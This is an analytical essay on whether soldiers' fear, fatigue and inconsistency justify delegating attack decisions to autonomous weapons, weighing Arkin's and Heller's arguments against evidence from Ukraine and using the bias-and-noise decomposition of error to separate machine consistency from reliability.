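# Human and machine unpredictability as an argument for autonomous weapons

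## Autonomous weapons and the decisions they take over

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Suppose an army posts an armed robot of this kind at a road checkpoint, beside a sentry in the fourteenth hour of his shift. After dark, a car approaches and does not slow down at the warning sign. The driver may be carrying a bomb, or may be lost or unable to read the sign, and there are only a few seconds to decide whether to shoot. Unlike the robot, the sentry is tired and afraid, and a bomb killed a friend of his at this post last week.

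Some roboticists, lawyers and governments argue that decisions to attack should pass to machines, at least once machines keep to the law of war as well as soldiers do. They reason that fear, anger and fatigue make soldiers unreliable when they decide whom to attack, and that machines have none of these. Academic defenders of this argument include the roboticist Ronald Arkin and the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, who wrote *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*. Critics reply that machines are unpredictable in their own way, above all in open environments. An open environment, such as a public road, is one where nobody can list every situation in advance and where people, including any enemy, react to the machine.

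Heller objects to the word "decision" because such a weapon only carries out targeting rules that people gave it before they switched it on. But people who write a rule such as "fire on vehicles that cross this line at speed" have not seen the particular vehicle the weapon will attack. Delegation means leaving that last step, choosing a particular target or deciding to attack it, to a machine.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

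The definition follows the one in Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the department counts a weapon as autonomous if it needs no further input to attack, even if an operator watches it and can override it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses nearly the same words. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, the ICRC says this means that the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. The user instead chooses a kind of target and an area. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains that sensors register heat, movement, shape or speed, and software compares the readings with a stored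 target profile.

No treaty defines the term "autonomous weapon". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds that different groups use competing definitions and that the same word can mean different things on different battlefields. In September 2026, governments agreed on a text about what such weapons are, but in November their conference in Geneva only extended the talks by two years, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV.

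A weapon can be uncrewed without being autonomous. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the camera feed, picks the target and attacks it from a distance. Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* cautions that these missions were not necessarily autonomous, since soldiers still steered the robots by remote control in a comparable operation near Lyptsi in December 2024.

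Many drones now finish an attack by themselves. A pilot finds and marks a target, then software takes over for the last seconds and holds the drone on course even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. Under the Pentagon's definition, such a drone is semi-autonomous because it can engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. In an example from Just Security, reconnaissance finds a particular formation of tanks, and a brigade launches a drone swarm against it twenty minutes later. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is no longer clear that an operator selected the targets.

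Software that recommends targets works at an earlier stage. Hindustan Times cites two Israeli systems, Lavender and The Gospel. According to +972 Magazine and the Guardian, these systems generate and rank targets for a person to approve. The Israeli military rejects that account and describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. A hurried officer may approve whatever is on such a list, which gives the software considerable influence over the decision, but a person still orders the attack.

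Older weapons that fire by themselves are harder to set apart because many of them fit the definition. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, shoots down incoming missiles without needing a sailor to fire it, and Heller lists it among the autonomous weapons that militaries have long used for defence. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, detects and destroys enemy radar emitters. CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, describes munitions that complete an attack by themselves after a person fires them.

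These weapons differ from the robot at the checkpoint in their task. Conroy (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, credits Phalanx-type close-in guns with high reliability within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, and on radar very little else resembles a missile closing on a ship. In its directive before the 2023 revision, the Department of Defense limited supervised autonomous weapons to the local defence of crewed installations and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and excluded humans as targets. Breaking Defense reported that under the 2023 version, supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles also need no senior review, provided they target equipment and not people. Such guns are automated for speed, a reason that applies even when the crew is calm and well rested, whereas the argument from soldiers' failings applies to choices about people.

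### Who approves the attack

Military writers describe a person's role in an attack by its place in a decision loop. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each attack. The robot at the checkpoint flags the car but doesn't fire until the sentry presses a button. With a human *on the loop*, the robot fires unless the sentry stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, the sentry switches the robot on at dusk and takes no part in what follows. Just Security roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons. Outlook India notes that none of these terms is an agreed legal category.

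Supervision is effective only to the extent that the supervisor has the time and information to intervene. If the robot fires half a second after classifying the car, and the sentry needs two seconds to take in the picture, the sentry cannot prevent the shot, even if the manual says the sentry is supervising the robot.

The same hardware can often operate under different levels of human control. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and carry out an entire mission. Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because somebody has chosen to let it act alone. An army could therefore change the level of human control without buying a new weapon.

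American doctrine already allows for such a change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes targeting principles that the Pentagon approved in April but did not publish. In them, the Pentagon foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official said in response that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

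### The law that applies at the checkpoint

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs conduct in war. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions sets out its rules on attacks most fully of any treaty. These rules bind states and people, so a machine "obeys" them only in the sense that its attacks are ones a law-abiding attacker could have made.

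*Distinction* requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A soldier may fire at a gunman on one roof but not at a woman hanging out washing on the next. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and an attacker cannot always tell from appearance whether they are doing so. A man digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain, and if the attacker is in doubt, the protocol requires treating him as a civilian.

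Under the rule of *proportionality*, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, an attacker may not bring down a full apartment block to destroy one army truck parked against its wall. The treaty gives no formula for "excessive", but under it, whether an attack is proportionate depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, not on the actual outcome. A commander who cannot predict roughly what a weapon will hit will therefore have difficulty applying the rule.

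*Precautions in attack* are the steps attackers must take to protect civilians before and during a strike. Attackers must do everything feasible to check the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, give warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be protected or the harm excessive. For example, a pilot about to bomb a fuel depot must hold off on seeing a school bus stop beside it. Once a weapon can no longer be recalled, meeting this duty depends on the limits people set before launch and the changes the software can detect.

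The law also protects people who are *hors de combat*, "out of the fight". A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands, or who lies unconscious from a wound, is no longer a lawful target as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A surrendering soldier's uniform looks the same as it did before, so his protection depends on his gesture and what it means.

A *wrongful engagement* is an attack on a person or object that the law protects, whether on purpose or by mistake. If the driver at the checkpoint was lost, shooting him is a wrongful engagement, though a sentry who made an honest and reasonable mistake may have committed no crime.

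### What is in use in 2026

Hindustan Times reports that both sides in the war in Ukraine routinely use last-mile autonomy. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, and that a human decides whether to use the technology. This fits an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Its *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that AI helps Ukrainian forces navigate and recognise and track targets, but that their systems typically do not find, select and engage targets independently.

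The best public evidence of attacks without human approval concerns Russian drones. Kateryna Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, judges that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat", a drone called the V2U. Ukrainian technicians who took intercepted V2Us apart found a computer able to run recognition software and none of the components an operator would need to control the drone. The missing radio is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the V2U after launch, but weaker evidence that software picked the target, since a drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates entered beforehand. To argue that software picked the target, Bondar relies on the drones' behaviour in battle, including independent target selection and group flight using visual markings. All her sources are open, including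 more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, and the technical analysis comes from Ukraine, a party to the war.

A strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 left stronger evidence. Operators launched about six small drones, with no radio link back, towards a petrol station 14 kilometres from the front, according to a New York Times investigation published in August and summarised by Hindustan Times. One drone missed its target, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there, killing three. The target was most likely the station's propane tanks. Investigators recovered an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer and could read the code that specified what the drone had been trained to attack. Without that code, they would have had little evidence of whether the drone picked its own target or followed a pilot's mark, because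 the two can look identical from the outside.

Bondar told the Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. Amy McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, calls it a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting. People had chosen the petrol station, and software chose only what to hit there. The deaths were still a wrongful engagement. As far as the published findings show, they resulted from a miss rather than from the software mistaking one kind of object for another.

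Other reports are weaker. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed claim that Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish Kargu-2 drones in Libya that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts considered the drones fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this. Heller wrote in 2023 that both sides in Ukraine were using autonomous weapons, the Russian Lancet and the Ukrainian Punisher, but added in a footnote that it was unclear whether either had flown fully autonomously, because a human normally supervises their missions.

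Just Security found no reports of the United States using offensive fully autonomous weapons, and no official statement that rules them out. The US Air Force had received its first two uncrewed fighter-type jets for experiments by late September 2026 and describes them as semi-autonomous. In January, Chinese state television showed a single soldier controlling a swarm of more than 200 drones. Nobody has independently verified the footage, and the advertised autonomy was for planning flight paths under jamming, not choosing targets.

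McAuliffe finds no reliable count of drones with autonomous functions, but they appear to be a small share of the millions of drones in the war. Activists cited by the Associated Press in November 2026 likewise said such drones were used in select instances and had not been widely rolled out. A few strikes are partly documented, but without a count of the flights behind them, it is impossible to calculate a rate of wrongful engagements and compare it with that of soldiers.

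## The argument and its premises

Nobody had such a rate in 2010 either, so Ronald Arkin argued from the record of soldiers and from what engineers might one day build. He ran the Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army Research Office funded part of his work. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin assumed that wars will continue and that armies will eventually fight them with autonomous robots. He asked whether engineers could build robots that follow the law of war better than soldiers do, since better compliance would save civilian lives, and he gave six reasons for expecting that they could.

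### Arkin's six reasons

Two of Arkin's six reasons concern human judgement that goes wrong under stress. One is emotion, because engineers can build a robot without the emotions that cloud a soldier's judgement, so it will not panic, or grow angry when a battle goes badly. Arkin quotes the philosopher Michael Walzer, who wrote that fear and hysteria are always latent in combat and push soldiers towards crime. A robot would also have no friend to avenge, as the sentry at the checkpoint does. Arkin does not include fatigue among his reasons. He counts endurance as a military benefit of robots, and only Heller's version makes lack of sleep part of the humanitarian case.

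The other is what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect and distort or ignore whatever contradicts it. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Heller cites the same disaster and adds that the operators ignored information from the ship's combat system that the aircraft was climbing, not descending. Such mistakes consistently lean towards what the crew expects, so they are more systematic than erratic. Arkin claims only that robots "need not be vulnerable" to scenario fulfilment, so engineers would still have to avoid building it in.

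A robot also has no need to protect itself. When the sentry cannot tell who is in the car, waiting another second may get him killed, so he has a reason to shoot first. An army can accept the loss of a robot, so a commander can order it to hold fire until the target is clear. This reason has only partly to do with unpredictability, because a perfectly calm sentry would face the same choice. The advantage shrinks if soldiers are asleep in a barracks behind the checkpoint, because holding fire then risks their lives as well as the robot.

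Arkin's other three reasons are unrelated to unpredictability. He expects robots to carry sensors better than human eyes and ears, including radar that works through walls and instruments that detect sound and ground vibration. He also expects them to combine information from many sources before firing, faster than a person can. He suggests that a robot working alongside soldiers could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and that its presence alone might make soldiers behave better.

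A calm and rested sentry would benefit from most of this too. If a radar can show the inside of the car, it can send the picture to the sentry's screen, and a robot can report war crimes without being armed. A soldier who fires a gun by remote control also doesn't have to fear for his own life. Arkin replies that distance brings its own danger, because drone operators in Nevada who bomb people in Afghanistan may forget that they are killing human beings. Still, only the points about emotion and scenario fulfilment, and the point about speed when there is no time to consult anyone, are reasons to take the choice of target away from people.

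### The limits Arkin sets

Arkin is convinced that robots can behave more ethically in battle than soldiers, whose record he considers poor, though he does not expect robots to be "perfectly ethical". To support this, he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq and a long list of reasons why soldiers commit war crimes. He calls his engineering work very preliminary and says it is too early to tell whether it will succeed.

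He ends with five unsolved problems. Somebody has to translate treaties and battlefield ethics into rules that a computer can apply in real time. The robot's design has to guarantee that it acts only within those rules. Its software has to distinguish combatants from civilians much better than existing software could. If the robot does break a rule, it has to be able to adjust its own constraints afterwards. And everyone involved has to know who is responsible for what it does. The driver's safety at the checkpoint depends mostly on the software, because a robot that can't tell a lost civilian from an attacker will shoot him even if it stays calm.

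Arkin narrowed the claim further in a later paper, *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, written no earlier than 2013. He thinks robots can outperform soldiers mainly where "bounded morality" applies, meaning in narrow and highly specific situations. In his view, a robot does not need all of a person's moral faculties if its mission is limited enough that a few rules cover whatever is likely to happen. An attack on a tank column in an empty desert might qualify. Arkin wants such robots to work as adjuncts to soldiers in wars between states. He writes that they are not a short-term goal for current conflicts, which are typically counterinsurgencies, and that even in bounded situations success will come "not soon and not easily".

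This rules out the robot at the checkpoint, at least for now, because a road post where any car may carry a family or a bomb, a typical scene in a counterinsurgency, is far from a bounded situation. Arkin's prototype had run only in simulation, and he lists recognising people who are out of the fight among the profound problems still to be solved. He opposed an outright ban as premature but supported a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. He thought there might even be a moral duty to use robots if they came to obey the law better than soldiers do.

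### Heller's comparison with real soldiers

Arkin mostly describes what robots could become, while much of Heller's 2023 article is about how soldiers actually think and behave. Critics say that a machine lacks the human understanding that the law requires. Heller replies that they are comparing the machine with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, sets his fear aside and acts on his decisions.

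Heller takes up a standard example of the critics, in which a soldier comes upon children playing with realistic toy guns while their mother looks on in fear. The critics argue that a human can understand this scene but a machine may not. Heller agrees that the soldier has the advantage, but points out that the soldier must see that the mother is frightened and not angry, realise that the boys are playing, conclude that they are not taking part in the fighting, and lower his weapon before he fires in self-defence. Heller then supposes that the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and has just watched a friend die, that there is fighting all around him, and that the boys are fifteen. He thinks this soldier may still be able to understand the scene, but is very likely to make a mistake at one of these steps.

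The roboticist Noel Sharkey proposed a different remedy: spending the money on better ethical training and monitoring for soldiers. Heller considers this close to hopeless. He cites reviews for the American and Canadian militaries that found little promise in attempts to train biases out of people who must decide quickly. If he is right, an army cannot simply train away soldiers' biases and keep them in charge. People still write an autonomous weapon's targeting rules and switch it on, and they have biases too. Heller answers that they do this work before the battle, with time to think and nobody shooting at them. That is a real advantage, but they have not yet seen the people or the place the weapon will encounter.

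Three scholars published replies, and Heller answered them in 2025 in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, where he states the relational standard most clearly. Under that standard, an army may use an autonomous weapon in a particular combat situation only if the weapon can comply with international humanitarian law there at least as well as human soldiers can. The weapon does not have to reach any fixed level of accuracy. The state that wants to use the weapon must show that the weapon meets the standard separately for each situation.

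Heller expects machines to comply with the law well enough in the air and at sea before long. In close fighting in dense cities, he says, this may not happen for decades, "and perhaps never." He was more confident in 2023, when he called it only a matter of time until autonomous weapons complied with the law better than soldiers ever will, and wrote that their accuracy would eventually give them a significant advantage in close urban combat. In 2025 he calls his view a prediction that could be wrong, and says he will join the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots if machines never comply well enough.

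Marta Bo questioned whether anyone can compare the errors of soldiers and machines, because there are few statistics on how often soldiers attack the wrong target, and a machine's accuracy in a test may be a poor guide to how it will perform in new circumstances. Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic wrote that the behaviour of such systems is inherently unpredictable. Heller concedes this, but sees no moral argument against the machines if their unpredictable errors kill fewer civilians than the predictable errors of soldiers. He says that testing soldiers poses the same problem, since no army can train them for every circumstance or make them fear death in an exercise. He adds that a machine can go through many more training situations than a soldier can.

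The reply about unpredictability works if somebody already knows the two death tolls, but nobody does before the weapon goes into use, and an unpredictable machine's toll is hard to estimate. In the reply about testing, Heller writes that objections to a machine's data and testing make sense only if the problems with soldiers are less serious, and he faults his critics for not showing that they are. But his own standard puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, so under that standard the army may not use the machine if nobody can say whether soldiers or machines perform worse in unfamiliar situations.

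### How governments have used the argument

Governments also say that autonomy can protect civilians, but their version relies much less on the failings of soldiers. The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018) was a working paper for the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. In it the US government described five ways to reduce the risk to civilians:

- munitions that destroy or disable themselves when they are no longer needed
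- software that helps commanders notice civilians
- better estimates of what an attack will do
- automated targeting, including the selection and engagement of targets
- less need for soldiers to fire immediately in self-defence

The paper contains nothing about anger, panic or exhaustion. Its point about self-defence comes closest, because troops under fire have little time to check what they are shooting at, but the government's remedy is to keep people out of danger or give them more time, for instance by sending a remotely piloted aircraft or a ground robot ahead of a patrol. The paper's main evidence concerns precision. In Vietnam, hundreds of American sorties over seven years failed to destroy the Thanh Hoa bridge before a handful of laser-guided bombs succeeded. That is a good argument for guided bombs, but people had chosen the bridge as the target. Another example, a cluster munition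 whose parts seek out tanks and armoured vehicles, comes closer to delegating the choice of target to a machine, though it does not involve choosing between people. The government concluded that states should encourage such technology rather than stigmatise or ban it.

A version closer to Arkin's came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a panel mandated by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google. *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) reported that the panel's vice chairman, Robert Work, expected autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes in battle than humans do. "It is a moral imperative to at least pursue this hypothesis," Work said. Although he called it a hypothesis, he had been deputy secretary of defense, so his statement is about as close to an official endorsement as the argument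 gets in these documents.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of NSCAI's final report, makes the more careful claim that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties if people properly design, test and use them. It names misidentification of targets as the leading cause of inadvertent engagements but does not say how much of it comes from fear or tiredness, and a well-rested soldier can also mistake a pickup for a military vehicle. The commissioners wanted a human commander to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. They thought that once a person has authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon can carry out the remaining steps alone, and that requiring approval for every step might push commanders towards cruder unguided weapons. However, they wanted people to authorise the weapon's actions more often in a changing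 environment such as a city.

NSCAI opposed a global ban, but mainly for reasons other than unpredictability. States had not agreed on a definition, nobody could verify compliance without reading the weapons' code, and the commissioners expected Russia and China to make empty promises. The commissioners treated unpredictability as a problem with machines, listing the danger that poorly designed or misused weapons "could behave unpredictably".

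The same holds for much of the diplomacy of 2026. In November, when the Geneva conference extended its talks by two years, about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A government that votes against a treaty may have reasons like the commission's, so its vote does not show that it believes soldiers are less reliable than machines. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reported that the ICRC responded by calling for a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target humans. The reason Bloomberg reported for complete autonomy in the Pentagon's targeting principles of April 2026 was speed, as with Phalanx, not the failings of soldiers.

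### The five premises

In its usual short form, the argument from the unreliability of soldiers leaves out several steps. Written out in full, it has five premises.

1. Emotion and fatigue cause a substantial share of wrongful engagements.
2. Machines do not have these states.
3. Machines do not add as much wrongful harm through failures of their own.
4. People can show this before they use the machine.
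5. If they have shown it, they should delegate the decision to attack.

These premises imply that armies should delegate the decision, at least in situations where the premises hold. Premise 2 is the one that supporters state most often and critics are most willing to grant. Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, accepted that robots typically would not act out of revenge, panic or fear, but, as Heller recounts, he still opposed letting them decide.

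Premise 2 alone does not support the conclusion. A landmine has no emotions and does not tire, yet it blows up children as well as soldiers. Suppose that sentries at checkpoints wrongly fire on 20 cars in a year, 8 times because they are frightened, angry or exhausted and 12 times for other reasons, such as poor light or bad intelligence. Robots then replace them and avoid the 8 mistakes caused by emotion and fatigue. If the robots repeat the other 12 and add 5 new ones, for example by mistaking a roof rack for a weapon, the total falls to 17, but if they add 15, it rises to 27. The robots are equally free of emotion in both cases, but they do better than the sentries only if they add fewer mistakes than they remove, which is what premise 3 claims.

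Premise 1 determines how much there is to gain. If 1 of the 20 mistakes had been caused by emotion and fatigue instead of 8, removing emotion and fatigue could prevent only that one. Arkin's list of causes of war crimes includes revenge and frustration, but also unclear orders and pressure from above for a high body count. The last two would also affect a robot, through the people who instruct it. However, the better sensors he describes might prevent some of the 12 mistakes that have nothing to do with emotion.

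One can argue for autonomous weapons without premise 1. Under Heller's relational standard, a weapon passes if it obeys the law at least as well as soldiers do, for whatever reason, and the US government's 2018 paper relies on precision and information. Someone who argues this way can accept that soldiers are quite reliable and claim that machines are better. But the argument then doesn't use human unpredictability and depends entirely on how well the machines perform.

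Premise 4 matters because a commander has to decide before knowing the outcome. Suppose the robots would make only 17 mistakes, but no test could have distinguished this case from the one with 27. A commander who sends them out has gambled with other people's lives, even if it turns out well. The legal test is what an attacker could expect beforehand, and Arkin himself says that armies may not use these weapons until they have been shown to be able to distinguish targets and keep civilian harm proportionate.

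The first four premises are about what happens, and the conclusion is about what armies should do, so the argument needs premise 5 to connect them. Heyns rejected that premise because he thought a machine cannot do justice to the gravity of a decision to kill, even if it is more accurate than a person. Heller answers that it is wrong to refuse a weapon that would spare civilians, but his standard covers only when an army may use the weapon, not when it should. There could also be a third option, a sentry with the robot's sensors and a veto. If that sentry makes 10 mistakes, the robot's 17 are no reason to remove the sentry. Heller reports a similar objection from Bo, who argued that most armies plan to combine people and machines, so people versus machines is the wrong comparison.

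Premises 1 and 3 must also both be true of the same kind of fighting, which is difficult. The argument from emotion is most convincing for close fighting among civilians, where soldiers fear for their lives and have seconds to judge a stranger. Arkin makes no near-term claim about that kind of fighting, Heller says "perhaps never", and the American commission wanted more human authorisation for it. All three have more confidence in machines where there are few civilians and the targets are objects such as ships or aircraft. Soldiers who fire in those conditions are often far from the people they kill and in less danger themselves. Emotion can still affect them, as the crew of the Vincennes showed, but an army cannot use a frightened sentry's behaviour to support premise 1 if its evidence for premise 3 comes from missiles fired over the open sea.

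## Variability, predictability and reliability

People who call soldiers unpredictable usually mean that soldiers are inconsistent. A sentry at a checkpoint may let a car through on Monday and, after a night without sleep, fire on a very similar car on Thursday. The sentry who relieves him may do the opposite. The same word applied to a machine usually means that nobody can say what the machine will do in a situation unlike those in its tests, though it might do the same thing every time that situation arises. A robot can therefore be more consistent than any sentry and still act in ways the army using it did not expect.

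Heller defends machines as an alternative to unreliable soldiers, yet he also calls the soldiers' errors predictable. Both descriptions can be true. If frightened soldiers as a group shoot too readily, a general may be able to predict roughly how often they will do so, even though nobody can predict which soldier will shoot at which car.

### Bias and variability

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021), in *Noise*, distinguish two components of error in judgment. *Bias* is consistent error in one direction, measured as the distance between the average judgment and the correct one. *Variability*, which they call noise, is scatter among judgments of the same case. Officers who all underestimate the number of civilians in a district by about a third are biased. If half of them guess far too high and half far too low, their judgments are noisy, even if the average is right.

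Some of this scatter is between people. One sentry may be generally quicker to shoot than another, or two sentries may fire equally often but one distrusts vans and the other motorcycles. One person may also judge the same case differently from one day to the next. Kahneman told the Swiss bank UBS that physicians prescribe more opioids and antibiotics late in the afternoon than in the morning, when they are fresh. The argument about fear and fatigue relies mostly on this variation within a person, though physicians at the end of a shift are poor evidence of how large it is in soldiers under fire.

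The physicians' afternoon decisions all lean the same way, so one could also call this a bias. Kahneman counts it as noise because, to a patient, the time of the appointment should make no difference. At the checkpoint, a commander who knows that a sentry becomes jumpy after twelve hours can relieve him after ten. The lost driver doesn't know how long the sentry has been on duty, so to him the sentry's reaction is a matter of luck.

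An organisation can measure variability with a noise audit, a term from the book *Noise*, by having many people who do the same job judge the same case independently and comparing their answers. Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* recounts one such audit from the book. Executives at an insurance company expected their underwriters' figures to differ by about 10 percent, but the difference was about 55 percent. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Olivier Sibony reported that when any two analysts at an investment firm valued the same company, their valuations differed by 44 percent on average. These figures come from offices and don't show how much sentries differ, but an army could run the same kind of audit by showing a hundred sentries one video of an approaching car and counting how many would fire.

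A noise audit is easy to run because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot detect bias. A program that always gives the same output for the same input would show no noise, even if every output were wrong.

To combine bias and variability into one measure of error, statisticians take the difference between each judgment and the correct answer, square it, and average the squares. The result is the mean squared error, and it splits exactly into two parts:

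*mean squared error = bias² + variance*

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. The formula works because each error is the bias plus that judgment's distance from the average judgment. Squaring this sum produces a cross term, which averages to zero over all the judgments because the distances above and below the average cancel out.

### Counting the civilians in a building

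Suppose a building holds 10 civilians. Half of the officers who assess it estimate 5 and the other half estimate 13. Their average estimate is 9, which is 1 too low, so the bias is −1. Every estimate lies 4 away from the average, so the standard deviation is 4 and the variance is 16. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 1 + 16 = 17. Calculating it directly gives the same result, since the officers are off by 5 or by 3, and the squares of these errors, 25 and 9, average 17.

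A machine that always answers 9 has the same bias as the officers but no variance, so its error is only 1. Its large advantage over them comes entirely from consistency.

Programs have achieved something like this outside war. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) discusses research by Kleinberg and his colleagues in which an algorithm outperformed judges at deciding whether to grant bail. The article attributes this to the algorithm being less biased and "not at all noisy". The strictest judges were also strict with defendants who posed little risk. Had they been strict only with the riskiest, they could have prevented as much crime while jailing 48.2 percent as many people. This is good evidence that a program can beat experienced professionals at a judgment with serious consequences. But bail courts see similar cases year after year, and defendants don't usually adapt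 their behaviour to fool the algorithm, as an enemy would. Sunstein's *Governing by Algorithm* (2022) adds that algorithms eliminate noise but can reproduce discrimination already in their inputs.

Suppose the army moves the machine to an unfamiliar town, where a similar building also holds 10 civilians but the machine always estimates 4. The bias is now 6, the variance is still zero, and the error is 36. If the officers estimate as well as before, their error of 17 is less than half the machine's. They might also do worse in a strange town, but if their variance stayed the same, their average estimate would have to fall from 9 to about 5.5 for their error to match the machine's.

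The machine is perfectly consistent in both towns, so a commander cannot tell from its consistency that its answers have become worse. Because the officers disagree, the commander at least knows that the number is uncertain and that someone should look at the building again.

The difference matters once somebody acts on the estimates. Suppose the commander will strike only if the estimate is below 8. In the first town, half the officers would recommend a strike, while the machine never would. In the second town, the machine would recommend a strike every time. Removing variability means that similar buildings are treated alike, but if the machine is biased, it treats them all wrongly in the same way.

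Armies can also reduce variability without handing the decision to a machine. If one officer estimates 5 and another 13, their average is 9, the same as the machine's answer in the first town. Sibony recommends such averaging, provided that people write down their judgments independently. If the boss speaks first, he says, the others gradually converge on the boss's answer, which is a danger in a military staff. Averaging does not remove a bias that everyone shares, and a hundred copies of the machine would all answer 4. It also takes time, so a staff planning tomorrow's strike can use it, but the sentry with a few seconds to decide cannot.

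The formula has limits when applied to attacks. It penalises an estimate that is 3 too high as heavily as one that is 3 too low, although the low estimate is more likely to get civilians killed. It also needs a correct answer to compare judgments with. Hai-Jew (2023), in *Book review*, quotes the book's own warning that the error equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments". The formula can therefore score an estimate of how many people are in a building, since that number is a fact even if nobody outside knows it. It cannot score the proportionality assessment that uses the estimate, because whether ten deaths would be excessive in relation to the military advantage is an evaluative judgment.

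### What a user can know beforehand

In the building example, the reader knows what the machine will output in each town, but a commander about to use it for the first time in the second town does not. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), examined what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable.

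*Predictability* is how well a particular person can say beforehand what a system will do in a particular setting. *Reliability* is how often the system does what its users want. *Understandability* is how well a person can grasp why the system did what it did. In the second town, anyone who has seen the machine that always answers 4 at work there can predict its answer every time, but it is completely unreliable for counting civilians.

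Holland Michel separates technical from operational predictability. A system is technically predictable if it performs its task as consistently in use as it did in testing, and operationally predictable if the people who send it out can foresee its individual actions on that mission. His example, which Wood (2024) quotes in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, is a drone that maps a network of tunnels by itself. The drone may have excellent technical predictability and almost never fail, but its users still cannot say whether it will turn left at the third junction, because they don't know whether there is a third junction.

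A deterministic program always produces the same output from the same input, but it can still be unpredictable to its user, partly because the user doesn't know what the input will be. A robot at a checkpoint might run a simple rule, such as "fire on any vehicle that crosses this line at more than 40 kilometres an hour". Everyone there could predict how it will treat a given car, but nobody knows which cars will come tonight or who will be in them.

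With a more complicated program, the user may not be able to predict the output even for a known input. If a neural network classifies the cars, its output depends on a huge number of values set in training, too many for anyone to work through in their head. In practice, the user finds out by running the program, but the exact picture it will have to classify doesn't exist until the car arrives. Wood accepts that training cannot include every scenario from every angle and in every kind of weather, and concludes that such systems "will almost always have some inherent capacity to surprise us".

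Determinism also guarantees less consistency than it seems to. A sentry who sees the same car once at dusk and once in the rain treats it as one case, but a program receives two different inputs and may classify them differently, which looks to the driver just like a sentry's change of mood.

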